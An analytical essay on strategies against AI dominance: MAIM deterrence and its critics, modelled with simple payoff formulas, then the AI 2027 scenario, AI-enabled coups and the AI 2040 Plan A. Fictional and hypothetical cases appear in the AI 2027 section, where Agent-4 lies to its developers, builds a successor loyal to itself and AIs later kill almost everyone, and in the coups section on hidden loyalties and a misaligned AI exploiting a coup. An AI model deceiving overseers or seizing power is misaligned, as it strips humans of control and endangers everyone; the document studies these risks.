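Threats of sabotage may restrain a state with a large AI project, but they do little against a terrorist who needs only a stolen model. The second part of the strategy is therefore nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, developers would protect model weights from theft, and models would have safeguards to stop them from helping people make weapons such as engineered viruses. The third part is competitiveness, which includes using AI more widely in the armed forces and the economy and making more chips in the United States, which depends heavily on factories in Taiwan.

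*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China commission had recommended to Congress four months earlier. It argues that the plan assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled AI, without trying to prevent it. A project on that scale would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and thousands of people who might talk, so it would reveal the bid for dominance long before it could succeed, while the project was still easy to attack. The argument holds even if China does not want to race, since fear of the result would be reason enough for it to interfere.

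They also reject leaving AI developers alone, and they doubt that a voluntary halt would last without enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to enforce one, since a state that can see and disrupt its rival's project can hold the rival to an agreement. Deterrence could therefore begin with each government's own spies and later grow into inspections. But the strategy's competitive part works against such an agreement, because the United States would be trying to lead in AI while assuring China that it wasn't trying to lead by too much.

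### When a threat of sabotage works

A short formula shows what MAIM requires. Suppose a government is considering a bid for dominance. Let d be the chance that a rival detects the bid in time, and k the chance that the rival's sabotage then works. Let V be the value of dominance to the builder, C the cost of suffering sabotage, and R the payoff of restraint. The builder holds back if

(1 − dk)V − dkC < R

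The left side is the builder's expected payoff from trying. The builder wins V if nobody stops it and loses C if somebody does. Purely for illustration, let V be 100, C be 20 and R be 10. If d and k are both 0.9, the chance of stopping the project is 0.81, and trying is worth 19 − 16.2, or 2.8. That is less than R, so the threat deters the builder. If d is 0.5 and k is 0.6, trying is worth 70 − 6, or 64, and the builder goes ahead.

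| Case | Value of trying | Value of restraint | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9, k = 0.9, V = 100, C = 20 | 2.8 | 10 | Holds back |
| d = 0.5, k = 0.6, V = 100, C = 20 | 64 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| d = 0.9, k = 0.9, V = 200, C = 20 | 21.8 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| d = 0.5, k = 0.6, V = 100, C = 300 | −20 | 10 | Holds back |
| d = 0.9, k = 0.9, V = 100, C = 20, and restraint means losing the whole AI programme | 2.8 | −20 | Goes ahead |

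Rearranging the formula gives the condition for deterrence, dk > (V − R)/(V + C). With the original values, the threshold is 90/120, or 0.75, so a rival that always detects the bid but stops it only 70% of the time fails to deter it. The threshold approaches 1 as the perceived value of dominance rises.

The builder's fear of its own AI makes deterrence easier. If the builder thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and values that outcome at −100, then reaching superintelligence is worth only 40 on average. The threshold falls to 30/60, or 0.5.

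The formula also assumes that governments weigh gains and losses evenly. Abecassis notes that a cautious leadership might decline a gamble the formula favors, while leaders who expected a rival to destroy them anyway might accept terrible odds. He also doubts that either side is content with restraint, since China aims to match or exceed the United States and some Americans see AI as the way to protect Western values. A government that expects to fall behind will assign a low value to R.

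The rival has a decision to make as well. Let p be the chance, in the rival's judgment, that the project would bring dominance if left alone, L the rival's loss in that case, and E the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation and war. Attacking is worthwhile if

kpL > E

With k at 0.9, p at 0.5 and L at 100, the left side is 45. The rival attacks if it expects the attack to cost 30, but not if it expects 60. The builder knows that the rival's decision depends on this cost. If the builder thinks a rival that detected the project would attack only half the time, the chance of stopping the project falls from 0.81 to about 0.4, and the attempt is again worth about 51 to the builder.

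MAIM needs both conditions to hold, and a change that helps with one can undermine the other. Cheap, quiet sabotage makes E small and the threat believable. But if E is only 9, the rival expects to gain by attacking once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the project is dangerous. About nine out of ten attacks made on evidence that weak would hit a harmless project.

### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

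Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research entirely on their own. He calls it the most credible path to superintelligence. Abecassis doubts that it makes a workable red line. Three of his seven conditions for deterrence concern red lines, and he considers those three MAIM's biggest weakness. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a builder can keep taking steps each too small to justify an attack. Developers also can't target one ability precisely, because a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too.

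Events in 2026 support him. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published show AI gradually taking over their research, without reaching full automation. If China had wanted to object before it was too late, it is hard to say in which month it should have done so. But the figures also gave rivals a rough measure of how far this had gone, which nobody had in 2025.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on what rival governments can see. Hendrycks published the criticism in AI Frontiers, which he edits. The strategy emphasizes chips, computing power and data centres, but Arnold argues that better algorithms might matter as much and leave no trace visible from the air. He notes that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. He adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are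 developing advanced models, which makes monitoring harder. A spy sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so each side has reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

He describes two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might miss an important new design, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

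Arnold's DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks. The company had published the method and cost of its V3 model weeks before R1 came out, so officials had public warning. R1 also imitated something OpenAI had already done. A project that catches up with the leader isn't a bid for dominance, and missing it is a much smaller mistake than the one Arnold fears. His broader point still holds, because a leader could make a similar jump without publishing anything.

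Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks, although they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

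The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because no government shuts down a foreign power grid by accident, but a company that wants better products will drift towards automated research without meaning to threaten anybody. Ambiguity about where the line lies works best when everyone knows they are far from it, and AI companies may not know that.

Abecassis also found the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand transparency, but a state needs transparency to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thought the only way around this might be to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which he called unprecedented. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments already spy on one another's AI work and would build on that. This is a fair answer about where to start, but states would then make their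 first threats when their information was worst.

Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or amassing them in data centres. Factories and large data centres are far easier to watch than research, so d would rise. But states would also give up benefits of advanced AI, so R would fall. If restraint were worth 0 instead of 10, the threshold for dk would rise from 0.75 to about 0.83, which would matter little if detection became nearly certain. His proposal, which is close to the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted later that year, would forbid advanced AI development instead of policing its last stage.

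### Dispersed and protected computing

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough. Developers might spread training over many sites, move it after an attack, rebuild what they had lost, or physically protect their data centres. Abecassis adds that a developer who discovers interference can usually go back to an earlier version of the model. He cites Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges discovered in 2010, which probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them. He admits that this is a small sample.

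MAIM is a much weaker deterrent if sabotage only delays a project. Suppose a sabotaged builder recovers and still has an even chance of dominance. Being sabotaged is then worth 50 − 20, or 30, which is more than the 10 it would get by holding back. The builder would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* makes the same objection more simply, arguing that a delay isn't bad enough to deter anyone.

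Delay can matter more than these critics think. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so an attack that delayed the American leader by eight months would put China slightly ahead. The American project would lose its chance of a large advantage even if none of its models were permanently lost. Delay is much less effective against a leader that is several years ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the computing behind advanced AI is vulnerable for now because it fills very large, expensive and conspicuous data centres. They say that protecting these would take significant time and effort and slow the builder down, and that a government that did it while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. Under the original strategy, states would avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article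 suggested that states might even agree to keep their computing concentrated when they no longer needed to.

This asks a lot of a state, because data centres left open to a rival's attack are also open to criminals, terrorists and countries outside the agreement. Lax security also makes theft easier, although the strategy's nonproliferation part is meant to prevent it. The same commenter argued that stealing a rival's model counts as a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But a stolen model can spread further, and that can't be undone.

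*Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if AI projects became hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack and become dangerously unstable. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. He considers denial more stable but doubts that sabotage can make failure likely enough. A threat of punishment can make up for that. In the illustrative numbers, a rival with only a 30% chance of stopping the project can still deter it by raising C from 20 to 300. But a penalty that large would mean attacking non-AI targets, and perhaps war, which makes E so large that the builder may not believe the threat.

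### Whether anyone could react in time

Even a clear red line is useless if a state can reach superintelligence within days of crossing it. Abecassis noted that some people find a recursion that fast plausible. Arnold pointed to Bostrom's fast takeoff and doubted that spies and inspectors could keep up with anything like it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. The limited evidence from 2026 supports them, because Cunningham and colleagues found no self-sustaining acceleration, and because long training runs limit how quickly anyone can advance. But a few months may still be too short for deterrence to work. Suppose a recursion takes six months, a foreign agency needs two months to notice it, and its government needs another month to believe it and choose a response. That leaves three months. If the government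 needs a month at each of the ladder's four steps to act and see whether the builder backs down, superintelligence arrives before the last step.

A government that foresees this may skip the milder steps, so a fast recursion removes the gradual escalation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count on to prevent panic. Arnold describes how this could lead each side to reason that it will be attacked if the other thinks it is close, so it should attack first.

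Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections and talks that MAIM encourages would help states agree on an earlier one. This concedes a good deal to Abecassis, whose main recommendation was an earlier red line. The two sides still differ on whether states could reach an earlier line by starting with the late one. The late line's advantage is that governments can accept it without giving up any AI they now use.

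### What an attack would start

The RAND Corporation researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the strategy within days of its release, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (13 March 2025). They worried about premature attacks based on poor intelligence and described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They also argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a maiming attack, so if the two outcomes are equally bad, the threat adds no reason to stop.

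If R equals −C, the condition for holding back becomes (1 − dk)(V + C) < 0, which is impossible because neither factor can be negative. The builder therefore expects to do at least as well by trying as by holding back, however good the rival's spies and saboteurs are.

The objection is decisive if restraint means giving up AI. It has much less force against the proposal as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote it, because a state that avoided an intelligence recursion could keep its chatbots, scientific models and the income from both. R would then be well above −C. The difficulty is where to draw the line, since a late line leaves the builder a lot to lose but is hard to monitor, while an early one is easier to monitor but brings the losses from restraint closer to those from an attack.

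Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the threat makes that state spend money on protection, steers it towards less alarming methods and reveals its intentions to everyone else. They may be right, but slowing a determined state achieves less than deterring it. They also deny that the threat is aggressive, arguing that pursuing total dominance is coercive and that threatening to stop it is closer to self-defence.

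Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would dare to attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a strike on a US data centre would be worse. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to a serious risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney write that governments now consider training an AI legitimate and bombing a data centre outrageous, and MAIM requires them to change their minds about both. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to do so, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

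Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, which shows that a state will use force to keep another from a decisive weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and international inspectors had spent years measuring its uranium. China's bomb is a more instructive case. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it can now. However, a Chinese bomb didn't threaten America with total domination, so a government that expected a rival to build superintelligence might take more risks than the Johnson administration did.

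The best argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's position is that most of these dangers come from trying to build superintelligence, and would exist even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. A frightened government with poor information might attack anyway, and announcing escalation ladders and red lines could make such an attack less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* similarly argues that the race itself would raise the chances of a crisis over Taiwan turning into war.

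Still, a doctrine can affect how often governments consider attacking. MAIM encourages them to prepare sabotage, to see a rival's research as a possible act of war, and to regard disruption as proportionate. In the rival's condition, this raises p and lowers E. Talks and inspections have the opposite effect because they give governments better grounds for estimating p. The result depends on whether governments talk or prepare first, and preparing is easier because a government can do it alone and in secret.

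Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead reject MAIM, threaten massive retaliation for any maiming attack, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would make a rival's sabotage less likely to succeed and more dangerous to attempt. It would also make a bid for dominance easier, so a rival might attack before the defences were ready.

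### Whether dominance is attainable at all

MAIM would be unnecessary if superintelligence didn't allow one state to dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that it would. Perhaps no country will gain a large lead, since capability has grown at a manageable pace and China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. China might steal the winning model. And nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to survive an AI-assisted first strike and retaliate.

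The commenter defending the paper agreed with the first point and said it was compatible with MAIM. If the gap between the United States and China were sure to stay small, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. But accelerating progress might turn a lead of a short time into a large lead in capability, as in the earlier arguments about takeoff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the leading companies are planning for this. They quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and say states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

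So the threat of attack depends on governments' beliefs, which may differ. Suppose American officials think that superintelligence would mainly be good for business, while Chinese officials think it would end their independence. The Americans would see no bid for dominance in their own companies' work and no reason to hold back. The Chinese would see a high p and an enormous L, and might attack. The talks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend would be most valuable in a case like this, even to someone who rejects the rest of their strategy.

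Wildeford and Delaney also consider the opposite mistake, in which China fails to recognize what is happening and the United States gains a decisive advantage unopposed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that analysts in both countries understand the stakes, and that spies and cyber forces need little encouragement to watch a rival's AI and plan against it. That makes detection more likely, but political leaders would decide whether to attack, and they would have to be very confident in a theory about the future before they risked a war over it.

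### Advocacy and alternatives

The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of Hendrycks's centre, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. Some of what governments have done since is compatible with it. For example, after the summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. MAIM calls for this kind of communication, but a government that had never considered sabotage could have the same reasons to open such a channel. Researchers have paid MAIM more attention than governments have. By December 2025 there was enough writing on the subject for Delaney (2025) to review it as a separate literature in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

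Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that states rely on mutual restraint, assurances to one another and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A rival that trusts the builder's promises expects a smaller loss, so it has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, however, that no government would stake its survival on such a promise.

In April 2026 another of the RAND critics co-wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). It proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption, instead of racing for a first-mover advantage or restricting American progress. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and aims for AI projects that can survive an attack, so that attacking them isn't worth the trouble. This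 conflicts directly with the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want projects to be unable to survive an attack so that nobody attempts to dominate.

Both respond to the same quantity, k. With p at 0.5, L at 100 and E at 30, cutting k from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the rival's gain from attacking from 45 to 25, which is below E, so the rival leaves the project alone. The same cut lowers the builder's risk of failure from 0.81 to 0.45 and raises the value of a bid for dominance from 2.8 to 46. Which approach is better depends on whether one fears a mistaken attack more than a successful bid. Someone who doubts that dominance is possible should prefer resilience.

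Other work from 2026 explores restraint that doesn't depend on sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the builder's formula, this happens most simply when V is so low that trying isn't worthwhile even if nobody interferes. With a 50% chance of losing control and the values used above, reaching superintelligence would be worth nothing on average, so the builder would hold back without being threatened. The AI 2040 scenario, also from 2026, does include enforcement by force, however, through a regime for destroying computing power.

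## AI 2027, AI-enabled coups and AI 2040: dominance as the danger to prevent

Sabotage is a response to a bid for dominance, and since 2025 other writers have described how such a bid might happen, who would hold power if it succeeded, and how governments could make one impossible. The best-known description is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive advantage by hoarding innovations, later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario.

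### How a two-month lead grows

In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses each new model to speed up research on the next. The scenario measures this speedup with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to progress from better methods, which the authors think is about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

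| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved further | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In August 2027 China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI makes its research 10 times faster. At those rates OpenBrain does 50 months' worth of ordinary research in two months, which would take DeepCent five months. The gap in the story stays at two or three months because DeepCent's AI improves too, but each month brings far more progress than it did a year before. American defence officials begin to ask whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy blind and defenceless.

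Most of the gains also stay inside the leading company. DeepCent steals a copy of Agent-2 in February 2027, but OpenBrain then tightens its security, and by August the government has caught the last Chinese spy. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent about 10%. This meets the condition Kokotajlo added when he corrected his 2019 argument, that secrecy can give a project a decisive lead only if it does a large share of all research.

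The multipliers are the weakest part of the scenario. AI 2027 calls its forecast much less certain after 2026 and says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than forecast. The effect of AI on AI research that economists measured in 2026 was still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

### Two changed votes

In October 2027 somebody at OpenBrain leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 seems to be working against the company. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the scenario splits into two endings depending on whether the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

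In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. Both countries then build up weapons under AI management until 2029, when they agree to replace their AIs with one that is supposed to serve everybody. The American and Chinese AIs secretly design the replacement to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The singleton in this ending forms by treaty. America's leaders refused a pause because they were ahead, but they didn't control the AI that gave them the lead.

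In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The delay erases OpenBrain's lead. To restore it, the President uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

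In the slowdown ending, a small group of humans stays in control. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasize about taking over the world, but they hold back because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and because it is hard to hide a secret loyalty in an AI whose reasoning others can read. The committee also lets every member see everyone else's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot in private. A footnote borrows C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners" for people who can shape all later generations as they please, a position the misaligned AIs hold in the race ending and the Oversight Committee holds in the slowdown ending.

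AI 2027 favors slowing down over racing, but it doesn't recommend the rest of its slowdown ending. It presents that ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point as the race ending.

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its original speed from April 2025, superintelligence would arrive in about the spring of 2029 instead of December 2027. In July 2025 they had already pushed back their median date for an AI that can replace the best human programmers by a year and a half. They also explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

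The scenario was fairly accurate about China. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the measured lag of Chinese models. It was less accurate about American companies, which have usually matched one another's models faster than it assumed. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) responded by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. A one-month gap could still matter a great deal at a multiplier of 50, but it gives a leader less time to use its advantage.

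### Seizing power at home

The slowdown ending assumes that an obedient AI could let a few people take over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) studied that danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a report published the same month. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

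"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from the fact that even dictators now rely on soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. Many coups fail because enough of these people refuse. Bostrom's 100 conspirators also had reason to fear one another, but a leader with enough capable AI could do without most such people.

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier:

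- *Loyalty to one leader.* A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. Nobody would need to hide this, and each replacement could look like a way to save money.
- *Hidden loyalties.* A developer might train an AI to appear to serve its customers or the government while it really serves one person. If the army then used the AI widely, that person would control part of the army without its commanders knowing.
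- *Exclusive access.* A few people might have sole use of AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. This could happen because one company is far ahead of the others, or because a few people inside a company keep its best models to themselves.

In an interview, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three ways plotters could seize power. They might subvert an existing army, build their own armed forces with AI, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

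A coup requires an advantage over the other institutions of one country, which is a much lower standard than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A close race between companies would prevent only the exclusive access that comes from one company's lead, and would not stop a president who buys obedient AI from all of them. The two dangers are still connected, because someone who seized a country that was leading in AI would also gain its lead over the rest of the world.

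The report recommends that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several outside groups. It also recommends that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using more suppliers can reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose each supplier's AI has a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty. If one company supplies the whole army, the risk is 10%. If three companies supply a third each and a coup needs at least two of them, the risk falls below 3%. This calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent, so it doesn't hold if a head of state can put pressure on all three.

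Sharing models stops a few people from having sole use of a dangerous capability, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse or steal it. A sensible compromise would be to let courts, legislators and outside auditors use the models through the developer, without giving them copies.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup would give a misaligned AI an ideal chance to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry it out and couldn't easily ask other people to check the AI without revealing the plot.

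### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without a coup or a war. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, "Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?", Davidson attributes this possibility to accelerating growth. As with a lead in AI, a fixed lag matters more when growth is faster. A country one year behind the leader has 97% of its output if both grow at 3% a year, but only 25% if both grow at 300%.

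Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share today. If its output doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 20%, it would produce half the world's output in a little over two years, 90% in about six and a half and 99% in about eleven. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, so after ten years America has gained a factor of nine on China and "could easily crush its rival".

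A company would find this much harder. A country with a quarter of world output has to double its output relative to everyone else's fewer than five times to reach 90%. A company with output of $100 billion, in a world that produces $100 trillion, would have to do so about 13 times. Governments would have many years to tax it, break it up or take it over, unless it had gained influence over them first.

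The argument is weakest where growth depends on factories, mines and power stations, which take time to build. A country that sells its new products abroad also gives its customers some of the gains, so to outgrow other countries it would probably have to keep its best technology at home for a long time. Still, outgrowing is a difficult case for MAIM, because rivals would have to attack a country over its economic growth. Outgrowing also makes it harder to tell when anyone has begun a bid for dominance.

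### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which contains the recommendations left out of *AI 2027*. Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo call their recommendation Plan A and illustrate it with another scenario, in which the American government makes wise choices. They stress that the scenario isn't a prediction, and the AI Futures Project announced Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

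In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. They then trace existing chips through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of these existing chips. Nearly all chips go to licensed data centres that both sides inspect.

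Companies continue to train and sell AI inside those data centres, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and spend years using those systems to work on alignment. Developers publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, though data centres that serve customers can keep their work private. With the methods public, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Other governments join mainly as observers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan doesn't need a single global regulator and that America could start by regulating at home.

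The deal also covers economic growth, since a country that outgrew the others could dominate them without breaking any limit on AI. AI-driven industry has to stay in special zones that all the parties monitor.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to enforce the deal. America puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the violator's data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. Under MAIM, however, each state has to find a way to sabotage a rival that is trying to protect itself. Under Plan A, both sides agree to make themselves easy to sabotage, and each can use quite advanced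 AI in the meantime.

### Why remove the lead on purpose

*AI 2040* says the winner of a race is unlikely to have much of a lead, but also that a tiny group could control "the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. Both can be true if a short lead gives a large advantage, as it does in *AI 2027*. The winner would then have too little time to make its AI safe, but enough to take over the world if the AI happened to obey.

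Larsen and the others therefore reject the usual hope that a responsible company or country will win and behave well. They don't expect the leader to slow down voluntarily, and they think people will lose control of superintelligence if the race goes on. If someone does align it, they expect an extreme concentration of power. They suspect that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. They accept that choosing a lesser evil is generally right, but they won't advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or global dictatorship.

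Giving up the lead also makes a deal attractive to China. A government that is losing a race gains from an enforced tie but has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. And if everyone's research is public and a common ceiling applies, a company can't get ahead by skipping safety work. Without the ceiling, dozens of equal competitors would be in the most dangerous version of Bostrom's race.

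Plan A does accept one kind of singleton. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can launch a war or a coup. Governments, elected or not, keep control of ordinary policy. This is close to Bostrom's machine singleton that looks after security and goes almost unnoticed. The plan postpones this step until no single company or country can decide what the AIs should value, and uses the years before then to check that the AIs are safe. America and China would still have far more influence than any other country, since the others hardly get a vote.

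### What happens if the deal breaks

Astral Codex Ten's main reason for not delaying much longer than a decade is that arms agreements often end early. America left the Iran nuclear agreement a little over two years after it took effect, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. Better chips and methods will also let smaller projects build dangerous AI, until inspectors have little chance of finding them all.

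The most detailed criticism concerns what would happen if the deal broke down. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that the plan holds back software while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might therefore take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. A cheat could also use all the published methods that the deal had forbidden companies to run. Many more projects would have enough chips to attempt an explosion than in 2030, so any of them could fear that another was about to start.

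Whether the threat of destruction would prevent this depends on how quickly governments could act and whether they would be willing to carry it out. It might be too late if inspectors took several days to notice a violation, or if a government took several days to respond. If Europe also caught up, America would have to rely on China to destroy any European data centres that it could not reach itself, and China and Europe might cheat together.

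Davidson worries most that governments wouldn't carry out the threat. The logic of nuclear deterrence works against Plan A, because a government that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario it has about half as much computing power as America by 2040, but both countries keep reserves in storage that match their positions before the deal. If they destroyed everything else, China would be left with about a tenth as much computing power as America. Its leaders would have to believe that letting the explosion continue was even worse.

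Davidson suggests that AI could be programmed to destroy data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it. Another reviewer, Bayesian Investor, thinks AI may eventually make such agreements easier to enforce, but will be too weak to help much when Plan A first requires it.

Davidson's alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Less unused computing power would then build up, and governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips that already existed. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and AI that becomes capable through clever new methods may be harder to understand than AI that is simply larger. Plan A accepts that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. Davidson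 is unsure which approach is safer, and says the extra risk hardly matters to someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, but matters much more to someone who puts that risk at 10%.

Publishing all research has a similar problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* noted that publication conflicts with efforts to protect AI from theft and can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

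### The case for keeping a lead

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), under Plan B the United States would sabotage Chinese AI, under Plan C the leader would spend some of its lead on safety, under Plan D everyone would race, and under Plan S development would halt. One argument against a halt is that it would make a small secret project more dangerous, because nobody else would have advanced AI to counter it.

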